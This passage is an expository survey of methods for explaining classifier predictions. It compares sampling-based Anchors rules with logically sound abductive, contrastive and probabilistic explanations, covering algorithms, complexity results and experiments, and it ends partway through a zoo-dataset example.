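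Several of the results are reassuring. If the classifier ignores a word, the exhaustive version never puts that word in an anchor. If the classifier labels a text positive whenever it contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad", the anchor for a text with all three words is "good", the shorter of the two reasons. For linear classifiers, which add up a weighted score for each word, the method picks words in order of influence on the score and, under mild conditions, leaves out words that count against the prediction.

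Anchors can omit a word that the classifier depends on if the word is repeated often enough. For example, a classifier might call a review positive exactly when it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly consists of both words. If a review contains "very" several times, an altered copy loses the word only when every occurrence disappears, and each disappears with probability 1/2. With four occurrences, the chance of losing them all is 1/16, so the rule "contains 'good'" has a precision of 0.9375 and falls short of the required precision. With five, the chance is 1/32 and the precision is 0.969, so the rule passes and the anchor omits "very".

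In the official software, Lopardo and colleagues saw the same switch between four and five occurrences, with some variation from run to run. The precision guarantee holds in full here, but the rule "IF the review contains 'good' THEN positive" is false for every review that has "good" without "very", and such reviews are common. The sampling hardly ever produces one because it only makes copies of a review that contains "very" five times.

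The official software differs from the 2018 description in important ways. By default, it replaces words with the placeholder, while the paper describes replacing them with similar words. It looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the largest coverage, because short rules tend to cover more and coverage takes a lot of computation. (In Alibi, Seldon's text module by default stops at the first rule that passes.) The official software also doesn't reliably choose the most precise of the short rules. When the classifier is very confident, many short rules pass and the software chooses among them almost at random. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), a shorter companion paper, states that the implementation is not designed to output the best anchor.

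Their experiments show this randomness. They ran the software on three collections of reviews with a linear classifier and compared each anchor with the words the theory predicts, using a similarity score from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical sets). The average score was 0.69 for short restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp reviews and 0.32 for film reviews. On texts where the classifier's confidence was below 75%, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. So when the classifier is confident, two runs on the same text can give different explanations, both valid by the method's definition.

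The guarantee about irrelevant words also fails in the official software. Lopardo and colleagues built a classifier that gave the word "indie" no weight and ran the software 100 times on one text. "Indie" still appeared in four anchors, which they attribute to the approximate search. Such errors are infrequent, but a user who saw one of those anchors would have no way to tell that the word was irrelevant.

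For neural networks, the evidence is experimental and there is no proof. Near a given text, a network behaves roughly like a linear classifier. The anchors overlapped with the words to which the network's output was most sensitive, with average scores between 0.45 and 0.76. When a language model filled the gaps in a sample of 50 restaurant reviews, the overlap stayed high, at 0.83, but the anchors were longer and took ten times as long to compute.

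### Faster versions

Computing time has become a more serious problem as models have grown, because every sample requires running the model. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 513 seconds to explain one prediction by Llama 3 8B, an open language model they used to judge film reviews.

The remedy in MAnchors is to reuse work from earlier explanations. Before the search reaches an anchor, it finds short rules that apply widely but aren't yet precise enough. MAnchors stores one such rule, with a precision of about 0.8, for each input that it explains from scratch. When a new input resembles a stored one, MAnchors replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest feature of the new input. For example, a rule on the word "best" might become a rule on "nice". The ordinary search then continues from the new rule until the precision reaches 0.95.

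This cut the average time for Llama to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. For smaller models on tables, text and images, the method was between 1.7 and 2.1 times as fast as the original. The rules for Llama became longer, with an average of 5.4 conditions instead of 4.3, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. When a stored rule fits the new input poorly, some of its conditions remain and the search has to add others to compensate. *MAnchors* lists further extensions, including ReX (2025), which adapts Anchors and similar methods to models whose decisions depend on a history of inputs.

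Borrowing a starting point doesn't by itself weaken the precision guarantee, since MAnchors tests the finished rule on samples of the new input. The settings used in the experiments do weaken it. Yu and colleagues use δ = 0.6, which they describe as the original method's default, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues published 0.05. *MAnchors* defines δ once as the permitted risk and once as the confidence itself, so the experiments required a confidence of either 40% or 60%. At 40%, a single rule needs only 10 samples without a counterexample to pass as 95% precise, compared with 59 at the published setting.

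## The case for rules that hold without exception: abductive explanations

A university's classifier rejects a student who has work experience and is applying for the first time, but who failed the entrance exam and has poor grades. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, explain this rejection by the exam and the grades alone. This means the classifier would reject anyone with the same exam result and grades, whatever their other two features. There are four kinds of such applicant (with or without work experience, new or returning), and the classifier gives them admission probabilities of 0.02%, 0.16%, 3.5% and 25.5%. It admits only applicants who reach 50%, so it rejects all four kinds and the explanation is true.

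The claim that the other features make no difference covers every applicant who fits the description. If the classifier admitted even one of the four kinds, work experience or first-time status would matter and the explanation would be false, however rare such applicants were. Logic-based researchers apply the same test to anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an anchor as the part of an input that is sufficient for the prediction. But if a rule has a precision of 95%, its conditions aren't sufficient, because the other 5% of inputs that meet them get a different prediction.

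We can make certain claims about a classifier that works with probabilities because, once trained, it always gives the same answer for the same input. Shih and colleagues call this mapping from inputs to answers the decision function. Every trained classifier has one, whatever its internal structure, and statements about it are either true or false.

### Exceptions in high-stakes decisions

In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) tell a story about two friends, Clive and Bessie, who apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank declines Clive, and its software gives his age range (30–45) and income range (50,000–70,000) as the reasons. Bessie is baffled because the bank approved her loan for exactly the same reasons, and Clive sues.

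The story slightly misrepresents Anchors, because two rules with identical conditions and opposite classes can't both have high precision under one distribution. Their precisions add up to at most 1. But Clive's rule is a problem on its own. If Bessie meets its conditions and got her loan, something besides age and income decided Clive's case, and his explanation leaves it out.

An anchor always gives the right class for the instance it explains, so Clive is never the exception. The exceptions are other people to whom someone later applies the rule. Exceptions hardly matter for film reviews, but a doctor who applies a 95% rule to her next patient can't tell from the rule whether this patient is one of the 5%.

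Doctors rely on tests with known error rates, so this can't be an objection to every rule with exceptions, but it has more force here for two reasons. First, a model's owner can inspect the model to find out whether exceptions exist, whereas a test's error rate reflects facts about the body that nobody can look up. Second, the 95% depends on a distribution that the doctor's patients may not follow. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that the training data may be unavailable once a model is in use, may never have represented the real inputs, or may have gone out of date. A sound rule avoids this problem because its precision is 1 under every distribution that gives its conditions nonzero probability. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that formal methods are the only viable way to explain predictions in high-risk settings.

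### Weak and minimal explanations

A weak abductive explanation is a set of features whose values in the instance guarantee the prediction. It is an abductive explanation if removing any one of these features would lose the guarantee.

In the four-feature model, an instance with x1 = 0 gets class 1 if x2 = 1 or x4 = 1. In Marques-Silva's decision tree for this model, the instance (0, 0, 1, 1) follows the branches x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x4 = 1. The set {1, 2, 4} is therefore a weak abductive explanation, but it isn't minimal, because x1 = 0 and x4 = 1 guarantee class 1 whatever x2 is.

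Even a decision tree, which many people consider self-explanatory, can give reasons that include unnecessary conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that trees from leading learning programs often have such conditions on more than 80% of their paths.

A minimal explanation need not be the smallest one. In the admissions example, a student with all four features in her favor has three abductive explanations: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and a passed exam; and a first application, a passed exam and good grades. Each is enough on its own to admit her. All three are minimal because none contains another, although the first is shorter than the other two.

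Two groups arrived at this definition separately. Shih and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a "prime-implicant explanation". In logic, an implicant is a set of conditions that guarantees the truth of a formula, and it is prime if dropping any condition would remove the guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, started from abduction, reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. Here the observation is the prediction, and the hypotheses are the instance's feature values. Marques-Silva notes that the two definitions are equivalent.

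The methods differed more than the definitions. Shih's group converts the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of compressed decision tree, and computes explanations from the diagram, which can become enormous. Ignatiev's group describes the classifier as a set of constraints and queries a solver, a program that decides whether constraints can all hold at once, about one instance at a time. Most later work uses solvers, including the methods described below.

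### Testing one feature at a time

A sound rule stays sound when you add conditions, so any set of features that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient. Mathematicians call such a property monotone.

Conversely, if a set of features isn't sufficient, no subset of it is sufficient either. This makes minimality much easier to check. For a rule that mentions 20 features, testing every shorter rule drawn from those features would take over a million checks. But each shorter rule's features all belong to at least one of the 20 sets that leave out a single feature. If none of those 20 sets is sufficient, none of their subsets is either, so 20 checks are enough.

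Adding a condition to the rule on x3 lowered its precision, so precision isn't monotone. A set of conditions can therefore fall below a precision threshold even when a smaller set inside it meets the threshold, so testing a rule by removing conditions one at a time doesn't establish that it is minimal.

### How a model becomes a formula

A rule is sound if it has no counterexample. To check this, a solver searches for values that satisfy a formula combining a description of the model, the rule's conditions, and the requirement that the class differ from the predicted one. Any values that satisfy the formula are a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the formula is unsatisfiable and the rule is sound.

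For the four-feature model, a counterexample needs class 0. The model gives class 0 exactly when all three of these statements are true:

> x1 = 0 or x3 = 0
>
> x1 = 1 or x2 = 0
>
> x1 = 1 or x4 = 0

The rule "IF x3 = 1 AND x4 = 1 THEN 1" has no counterexample. Since x3 = 1, the top statement requires x1 = 0, and since x4 = 1, the bottom statement requires x1 = 1. No input can meet both requirements. This argument covers all four inputs that meet the rule's conditions, without running the model on any of them. For a model with many more features, the same kind of argument can cover more inputs than any computer could list.

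Without the condition x4 = 1, the top statement still requires x1 = 0, and the other two then require x2 = 0 and x4 = 0. Nothing conflicts, so the solver returns (0, 0, 1, 0), the only counterexample to the shortened rule.

The same approach works for neural networks, although the constraints involve arithmetic. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give the example of a network with two yes/no inputs and a single unit, whose output is t = max(x1 + x2 − 0.5, 0). The class is 1 if t is above zero. The maximum is awkward for a solver, so they replace it with simpler constraints:

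> x1 + x2 − 0.5 = t − s, with t ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
>
> if z = 1 then t ≤ 0; if z = 0 then s ≤ 0

The extra variable s absorbs the sum when it is negative, and the switch z, which is 0 or 1, forces t or s to be zero. The instance (1, 0) has class 1. To test whether x1 = 1 is sufficient for that class, the solver adds x1 = 1 and t = 0 to the constraints and leaves x2 free. The equation becomes 0.5 + x2 = −s. The left side is at least 0.5 and the right side is at most 0, so there is no solution, and x1 = 1 guarantees class 1. If x1 is free and x2 stays at 0, the solver finds the counterexample (0, 0). The only abductive explanation is therefore {1}.

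A larger network has one such block of constraints for every unit, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues used this encoding for networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Computing time is a serious problem for far larger models.

Sampling and solving differ most when neither finds a counterexample. A rule that passes 59 random samples may still have thousands of counterexamples, but it has none if a solver correctly finds the formula unsatisfiable.

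### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev and colleagues compute an abductive explanation by starting with all the features and trying to remove them one by one. A feature stays out if the remaining ones still guarantee the prediction, and goes back in if the solver finds a counterexample. Anchors works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty rule and adding conditions.

Here is the algorithm's run on the instance (0, 0, 1, 1), testing the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4:

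| Feature tested | Conditions that remain | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | none | remove 1 |
| 2 | x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | none | remove 2 |
| 3 | x4 = 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | keep 3 |
| 4 | x3 = 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | keep 4 |

The explanation is {3, 4}, or "IF x3 = 1 AND x4 = 1 THEN 1". One pass is enough because of monotonicity. The algorithm kept feature 3 because the rest of the set was insufficient. The set only gets smaller afterwards, so feature 3 can't become superfluous later.

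In the reverse order, the algorithm first tries to remove feature 4, but the counterexample (0, 0, 1, 0) prevents this. It then removes features 3 and 2, because x1 = 0 and x4 = 1 still guarantee class 1. It keeps feature 1, because x4 = 1 alone admits the counterexample (1, 0, 0, 1). The resulting explanation is {1, 4}.

Both rules are sound, and the algorithm gives no reason to prefer either. On images, the order in which pixels are tested can matter a good deal to the reader of the explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3, in pictures of 784 pixels. When they tested the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the algorithm removed the top of the picture and kept the bottom. They concede that such an explanation is logically correct but gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. When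 they started with the pixels far from the center, they got explanations that they thought people would find more natural.

The user of a formal method therefore chooses the order of testing, as the user of Anchors chooses a distribution. The order affects only which sound rule the algorithm returns, while the distribution can affect whether the rule Anchors returns is sound. Under the tilted distribution, for example, Anchors accepted the unsound rule "IF x3 = 1 THEN 1".

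The explanations were also long. In the digit pictures, they contained 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500. On twelve smaller datasets with 9 to 32 features, they contained about 60% of the features on average. For one credit dataset with 14 features, some predictions needed only one feature, while others needed all 14. Searching for the smallest explanation takes much more computing and shortened explanations only slightly. On breast cancer data with nine features, it cut the average from 5.15 features to 4.86.

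The algorithm is older than explainable AI. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace it to work from the early 1990s on finding the cause of contradictions in sets of constraints, and note that some see it in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* of 1843. Marques-Silva shows that the full list of an instance's feature values contradicts the model combined with the requirement that it predict another class. An abductive explanation is a part of that list that still produces the contradiction, but would not if any value were removed. Existing programs for locating contradictions can therefore find explanations.

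### What would have to change

Abductive explanations show why the model made a given prediction. A rejected applicant may care more about why the model didn't make a different one. A contrastive explanation shows this by giving a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values change while the other features stay fixed.

The four-feature instance has two contrastive explanations, {4} and {1, 3}. Changing x4 alone gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which has class 0. Changing x1 and x3 together gives (1, 0, 0, 1), which also has class 0, but changing either alone leaves the class at 1. These are the two counterexamples that stopped the deletion algorithm. The set of features on which a counterexample differs from the instance always contains a contrastive explanation.

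Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other through minimal hitting sets. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The contrastive explanations here are {4} and {1, 3}, so a hitting set must contain feature 4 and either feature 1 or feature 3. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {1, 4} and {3, 4}, which are the abductive explanations. In the other direction, the minimal hitting sets of {1, 4} and {3, 4} are {4} and {1, 3}, which are the contrastive explanations.

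This is true of every classifier and instance. If a set S misses some contrastive explanation, one can change the features in that explanation, leave all of S as it was, and get a different class, so S isn't sufficient. Conversely, if S isn't sufficient, some counterexample agrees with the instance on S but has a different class. The features on which the two differ contain a contrastive explanation that S misses. So the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. The result builds on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty equipment. As Marques-Silva describes the connection, a minimal set of components that can't all be working corresponds to an abductive explanation.

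Researchers use the duality to list all explanations of a prediction, which can settle questions that a single rule can't. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give the example of a declined loan, where it would be crucial to know whether any explanation includes gender. Finding one rule without gender wouldn't settle this, since another might include it. In the four-feature model, x2 appears in no explanation of either kind, so it is irrelevant to this prediction even though the decision tree tests it before reaching the prediction. Feature 4 appears in every abductive explanation, so no sound and minimal rule for this instance can leave it out.

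Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* that a contrastive explanation makes a change of prediction possible but does not guarantee it. If {income} is a contrastive explanation, some other income would change the decision, but not every other income would. They define a stronger version that also names the features that have to stay the same. In the four-feature model, setting x4 to 0 guarantees class 0 as long as x1 and x2 remain 0, whatever the value of x3.

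### Why sound rules cannot conflict

No applicant can meet both a sound rule for "approve" and a sound rule for "decline", because the classifier would have to give that applicant both answers. If two instances have different classes, and each has a sound rule whose conditions fix the values of features, then the two rules must require different values for at least one feature they share. Otherwise, an input could combine the values that both rules require with any values for the remaining features. Feature space contains every combination of values, so it would include this input, which would meet both rules.

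This means that if Bessie and Clive both had sound rules of this form, they could compare the rules and find at least one feature that both rules mention and on which Bessie and Clive differ. The bank's software didn't let them do this. In the four-feature model, compare the instance (0, 0, 1, 1), which has class 1, with (0, 0, 1, 0), which has class 0. The minimal sound rules for the first instance are "x3 = 1 and x4 = 1" and "x1 = 0 and x4 = 1". The only one for the second is "x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x4 = 0". Whichever rule we use for the first instance, x4 is the feature that appears in both rules with different values.

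Anchors for different classes can overlap. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely because anchors have high precision and because their procedure for choosing which anchors to show a user favors those that overlap little.

Two high-precision anchors with different predictions can conflict on only a small share of inputs, because any input that meets both is an exception to at least one. If each anchor covers 10% of inputs with a precision of 95%, at most 0.5% of all inputs are exceptions to each, so the two can conflict on at most 1%. But this limit rises with the number of anchors, and for 100 anchors of this kind it is half of all inputs. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* reports that such conflicts do occur in practice.

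The warning that Ribeiro and colleagues suggest is sensible when someone has both anchors, but it doesn't help Clive, who has only his own. Raising the threshold makes conflicts rarer but can't rule them out while any exceptions remain.

### What the guarantee covers

Marques-Silva calls abductive explanations "localized", meaning that each is computed for a single instance but holds throughout feature space. The guarantee covers only the trained model used to compute the explanation. If the bank retrains its classifier, even on the same data, a previously sound rule may have counterexamples.

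Voting records from the US House of Representatives show how much the rules depend on the model. Shih and colleagues trained a simple probabilistic classifier to identify a member's party from 16 votes. For one Republican, the shortest sound rules contained nine votes, including votes to freeze physicians' fees and to send aid to El Salvador. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data, and the rules for the same member contained only three to five votes. Each rule is sound for its own classifier, but the networks' rules all have counterexamples in the probabilistic classifier, because no rule with fewer than nine votes is sound there for this member.

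So none of the rules establishes what makes a member of Congress a Republican. The probabilistic classifier was right about 91% of the time, and its mistaken predictions have sound rules too. A sound rule for a mistaken prediction can help someone look for the fault, but having a sound rule is not evidence that a prediction is correct.

The method also requires a complete description of the model, whereas Anchors only needs to run it. A rejected customer usually can't provide that description, though a bank can. The guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list this as a limitation, because a rule may need extra conditions only to exclude inputs that could never occur.

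## The case for rules with a proved probability

Some researchers accept a few exceptions to get a shorter rule, but they compute or bound the proportion of exceptions from the model, whereas Anchors estimates it. They also want a proof that the rule has no unnecessary conditions, which Anchors doesn't give.

Sound rules often have more than nine features. Subercaseaux and colleagues, citing a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, say that is probably too many for a person to take in.

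### Counting the exceptions

The central definition comes from a 2021 paper by Wäldchen and colleagues. A set S of features is δ-relevant for an instance v if fixing those features secures the prediction with probability at least δ. (For Anchors, δ was the risk of an unlucky sample, but here it is the threshold.) Izza and colleagues call such a set a weak probabilistic abductive explanation and write the condition as a ratio of two counts:

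> (inputs that agree with v on S and get v's class) ÷ (inputs that agree with v on S) ≥ δ

The ratio gives every input in feature space the same weight. This amounts to assuming that the features are independent and that all values of a feature are equally likely.

Decision trees make the counting easy because each input follows exactly one path. Suppose x3 is fixed at 1 in the four-feature tree. The path with x1 = 1 leaves x2 and x4 free, so it covers four inputs, all with class 1. The path with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 covers two more inputs with class 1. The two paths with x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 cover one input each, and only the one with x4 = 0 ends in class 0. The precision is therefore exactly 7/8. The amount of counting grows with the size of the tree, which is usually tiny compared with feature space.

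Izza and colleagues also count exceptions for naive Bayes classifiers, which in effect add up a score for each feature value and compare the total with a threshold. Their algorithm fills in a table of how many combinations of values for the first k features reach each possible total. In one example, four features each take the value 1, 2 or 3, and the class is 1 if they add up to at least 8, as they do in 50 of the 81 combinations. If a rule fixes one feature at 1 and another at 3, six of the nine remaining combinations give class 1, so the rule's precision is 2/3. The table requires whole numbers, so in the experiments they rounded the classifier's probabilities to three decimal places. This caused a negligible loss of accuracy, and the counts are exact for the rounded classifier.

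### Why deletion stops working

A minimum-size rule is the shortest rule that reaches the threshold. A subset-minimal rule contains no smaller rule that reaches the threshold. The term "probabilistic abductive explanation", used without qualification, means a subset-minimal rule. A locally minimal rule falls below the threshold if any single feature is dropped. For sound rules, local minimality and subset-minimality are equivalent, which is why the deletion algorithm works. For rules with exceptions they can differ, because precision isn't monotone.

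For example, adding x2 = 0 to the rule on x3 lowers its precision from 7/8 to 3/4, because the new condition excludes four inputs with class 1 and keeps the one exception.

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this makes deletion fail. The tree has three yes/no features and gives class 0 when exactly two of them are 1, and class 1 otherwise. The instance is (1, 1, 1) and the threshold is 5/8. The empty rule meets the threshold, since five of the eight inputs have class 1. But dropping any one feature from the full list leaves two inputs with different classes, so the precision is only 1/2. Deletion therefore keeps all three features when none was needed.

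A single pass may not even produce a locally minimal rule. Here is a run on the four-feature instance (0, 0, 1, 1) with a threshold of 0.8, testing the features in the order 4, 2, 1, 3:

| Feature tested | Conditions that remain | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 | 1/2 | keep 4 |
| 2 | x1 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 | remove 2 |
| 1 | x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 | remove 1 |
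| 3 | x4 = 1 | 3/4 | keep 3 |

The pass returns {3, 4}, but feature 4 could now be removed, because x3 = 1 alone has a precision of 7/8. Feature 4 was necessary only while x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 were still in the rule. As printed, Izza and colleagues' algorithm makes a single pass, so it can return a rule with an unnecessary feature. An algorithm in Bassan and colleagues avoids this by testing the remaining features again until none can be removed.

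In practice, deletion did well on decision trees. Izza and colleagues tested it on seven datasets with thresholds of 90%, 95% and 100%, and in every case at least 96% of the rules it returned were subset-minimal.

### How hard the search is

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for classifiers written as logical formulas, deciding whether an instance has a δ-relevant set of a given size is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. Roughly, a program has to search exponentially many sets for the right one and count the exceptions to each candidate, and both tasks are hard on their own.

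Finding a rule that is nearly the shortest is also hard. As Subercaseaux and colleagues summarize the result, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a rule within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, for d features and any α above zero, unless P = NP. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which few computer scientists believe.) A rule that lists all d features is at most d times as long as the shortest, and an efficient algorithm can't guarantee much better than that.

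Allowing exceptions makes rules shorter but harder to find, even for decision trees, where counting is easy. Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds minimum-size rules for trees, whatever the threshold. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm finds subset-minimal rules for every threshold the user might choose. The second result is more surprising, because deletion easily finds subset-minimal sound rules for trees.

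Arenas and colleagues also identified easier cases. One is a tree in which no subtree shares more than a few features with the rest. Another is a monotone model, where changing a 0 to a 1 never turns class 1 into class 0, provided that counting is easy. If such a model gives the instance class 1, fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the rule's precision, and fixing one at 0 never raises it. Repeated deletion therefore never stops while the rule still has surplus features, because the algorithm can safely drop one that is fixed at 0, or any of them if all are fixed at 1.

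### How much shorter the rules get

These are worst-case results, but many practical cases are manageable. The table gives average results for locally minimal rules. The figures for trees and naive Bayes come from the 2022 paper by Izza and colleagues. Those for random forests (collections of trees that vote) and binarized neural networks (whose internal signals take only two values) come from *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023).

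| Classifier and data | Threshold | Features in a sound rule | Features in the shorter rule | Time for the shorter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, spam email | 95% | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.01 s |
| Decision tree, letters | 95% | 8.2 | 8.0 | under 0.01 s |
| Naive Bayes, mushrooms | 95% | 10.7 | 5.1 | under 2 s |
| Random forest, ionosphere radar | 95% | 21.5 | 2.9 | 6.6 s |
| Random forest, parity | 95% | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.4 s |
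| Binarized network, digits 0 and 8 | 99% | 28.8 | 10.1 | 345 s |
| Binarized network, digits 2 and 6 | 99% | 18.6 | 12.0 | 28 s |

The reduction ranges from almost nothing to 87%. Parity is a predictable failure because the correct class depends on whether a count is odd or even, so leaving out one relevant feature makes both classes equally likely.

Some rules stay long even with a lower threshold. For a naive Bayes classifier trained on chess positions, Izza and colleagues aimed for rules with at most seven features. They succeeded for only 64% of the instances, even when they lowered the threshold from 98% to 90%.

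A shorter rule can also take much longer to compute. Computing a sound rule for the networks took about half a second, but shortening one took up to several minutes, and 11 of 100 attempts for the digits 0 and 8 ran out of time.

On the spam tree, Anchors averaged 24 seconds and 6.3 conditions per rule when it sampled from the training data. With uniform samples, which match the assumption behind the counts, it averaged 835 seconds and 28 conditions. The counting method had an advantage in this comparison because it used the tree's structure, while Anchors had access only to the tree's predictions.

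### Estimates with a stated error

Exact counting is infeasible for large forests and networks, so the 2023 paper estimates the precision at each deletion step. One of its two methods draws random inputs, as Anchors does. To keep 95% confidence overall, the algorithm divides the allowed 5% chance of error among its tests. With 20 features, each test needs 1,337 samples to get within 0.05 of the true precision.

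With these settings and a threshold of 0.95, one can be 95% confident that the finished rule has a precision of at least 0.90. The tolerance also affects minimality, since the algorithm may keep a feature only because an estimate came out slightly low.

The other method uses ApproxMC, a program that estimates how many solutions a logical formula has, to within a chosen factor of the true number and with a chosen confidence. Limiting the error to a factor gives a much stronger guarantee than limiting it to a fixed margin when the probability is small, but the two guarantees are almost the same when the probability is near 1, as it is for useful rules. Izza and colleagues got similar results from both methods for thresholds up to 97%, and sampling was much faster.

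*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* had already warned that approximate computation might lose the formal guarantees of relevant sets. The guarantee that remains here is of the same kind as the one Anchors gives, with more careful accounting for error.

### Linear models

A linear model compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The shortest sound rule for such a model is easy to find, but computing a rule's exact precision is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

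Choosing the features is simple when all inputs are equally likely. Subercaseaux and colleagues score each feature by how far changing it would push the total toward the other class. In their example, the weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, the threshold is 5, and the instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a total of 6. Changing the first feature would lower the total by 5, the third by 3 and the fourth by 2. Changing either of the others would raise it. Adding features from the highest score down raises the precision from 1/4 for the empty rule to 1/2, then 7/8, then 1. They prove that this order always gives a shortest rule for any precision the user requires.

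Sampling can estimate a rule's precision, except when the precision is so close to the required level that the estimate can't show whether it is above or below. The algorithm avoids most such cases by picking the required level at random from a small interval around the one requested. A customer who asks for a 95% rule might therefore get the shortest rule for 94.3%. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Subercaseaux and colleagues call linear models the first class with such a result, but acknowledge that the method still takes a lot of computation. For 500 features, an interval of 0.1 on either side and a 1% risk of failure, their formula gives over a hundred million samples at each step of the search.

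They also show that a small error in the threshold can cause a large error in the length of the shortest rule. For some linear models, raising the threshold slightly multiplies that length by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features.

Deletion is safe for linear models with independent features, because every locally minimal rule is then also subset-minimal. The reason is much the same as in monotone models. Each condition either raises or lowers the rule's probability, whatever the other conditions are.

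### Averages over all instances

Bassan and colleagues (2026) show that the difficulty comes from explaining a single instance. In their framework, finding a sufficient or contrastive explanation, with or without exceptions, means finding a small set of features whose value reaches a threshold. A sufficient set's value is its precision when the explanation covers one instance, and its average precision over instances drawn from the same distribution when it covers the whole model.

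Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing more features never lowers the average precision across instances. In the four-feature model with equally likely inputs, fixing x3 at each instance's own value gives an average precision of 0.656. Fixing x2 as well raises the average to 0.688, even though it lowers the precision for the instance (0, 0, 1, 1) from 7/8 to 3/4.

Deletion therefore finds subset-minimal sets for the whole model. It takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for any model that runs in polynomial time if the distribution is a fixed dataset. For a single instance, the same task is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even with a fixed dataset. Finding the shortest set for a single instance is harder still, since no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the shortest length unless P = NP.

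Contrastive explanations follow a similar pattern. The value of a contrastive explanation is the probability that redrawing its features changes the prediction. When the explanation covers the whole model and the features are independent, each added feature contributes less to this value as the set grows. An algorithm that always adds the most useful feature then finds a set that is longer than the shortest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

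None of this helps a declined applicant who wants to know why. A set with high average precision may have low precision for the applicant's case, as {2, 3} does for (0, 0, 1, 1).

### What each probability refers to

The guarantee behind a claim that a rule is 95% precise depends on how the precision was calculated. Anchors estimates precision under the perturbation distribution and gives a confidence level for the estimate. An exact count has no sampling error and so needs no confidence level, but it weights all points in feature space equally and requires a full description of the model.

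Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) give an efficient algorithm that only queries the model. It works as if it had learned a decision tree that imitates the model. According to Arenas and colleagues, it succeeds with a certain probability and returns explanations that are short compared with an average, which Subercaseaux and colleagues describe as the length of the shortest sound rule, averaged over all possible inputs. So if the average is twenty features, a person whose case has a two-feature rule is not guaranteed to get it.

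*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) argues that learning a decision tree may not be enough to reveal logically sound explanations. This is a good reason not to treat the results as sound rules, but it is a weaker objection to an algorithm that guarantees only a high probability.

The more serious objection from the logical side is that every probability depends on a distribution, and it applies to all these methods. The precision of the rule on x3, for example, changed with the distribution. Counting removes the sampling error but can't correct a badly chosen distribution. Equal weights describe a bank's customers poorly, since they make an 18-year-old with forty years of employment as likely as any other applicant. Anchors may be more realistic here when it samples from real data. Arenas and colleagues leave correlated features to future work.

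Those who accept rules with exceptions reply that certainty can require a rule that nobody can read. Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine a bank customer who asks for a 95% rule. They expect her to mind a longer rule much more than one that holds for only 94.9997% of applicants. For the bank, though, overstating a rule's precision would be misleading and could lead to legal trouble. They suggest that the bank set its threshold slightly above 95%, so that the error can't take the rule's precision below 95%.

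A bank could also give the customer both rules, since the deletion method produces the short rule by removing conditions from a sound one. For the radar data, the short rule would have about three features and be right 96% of the time on average, while the sound rule would need about nineteen more features.

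## How often Anchors rules fail when every input is checked

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, trained a small classifier on a well-known dataset of zoo animals. It correctly classes the pit viper as a reptile. When they used Anchors to explain this prediction, they got the following rule:

> IF no hair AND no milk AND not toothed AND no fins THEN reptile

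The same dataset contains a toad, which meets all four conditions. The classifier calls it an amphibian.

The model is a set of seven boosted trees, one for each class. Each tree tests a single condition and gives its class a score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) lists the scores, which are rounded to three decimals in the table.

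| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.055 | 0.008 | −0.055 | **0.008** |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.285 | −0.055 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.184 | −0.055 | −0.055 | −0.055 |
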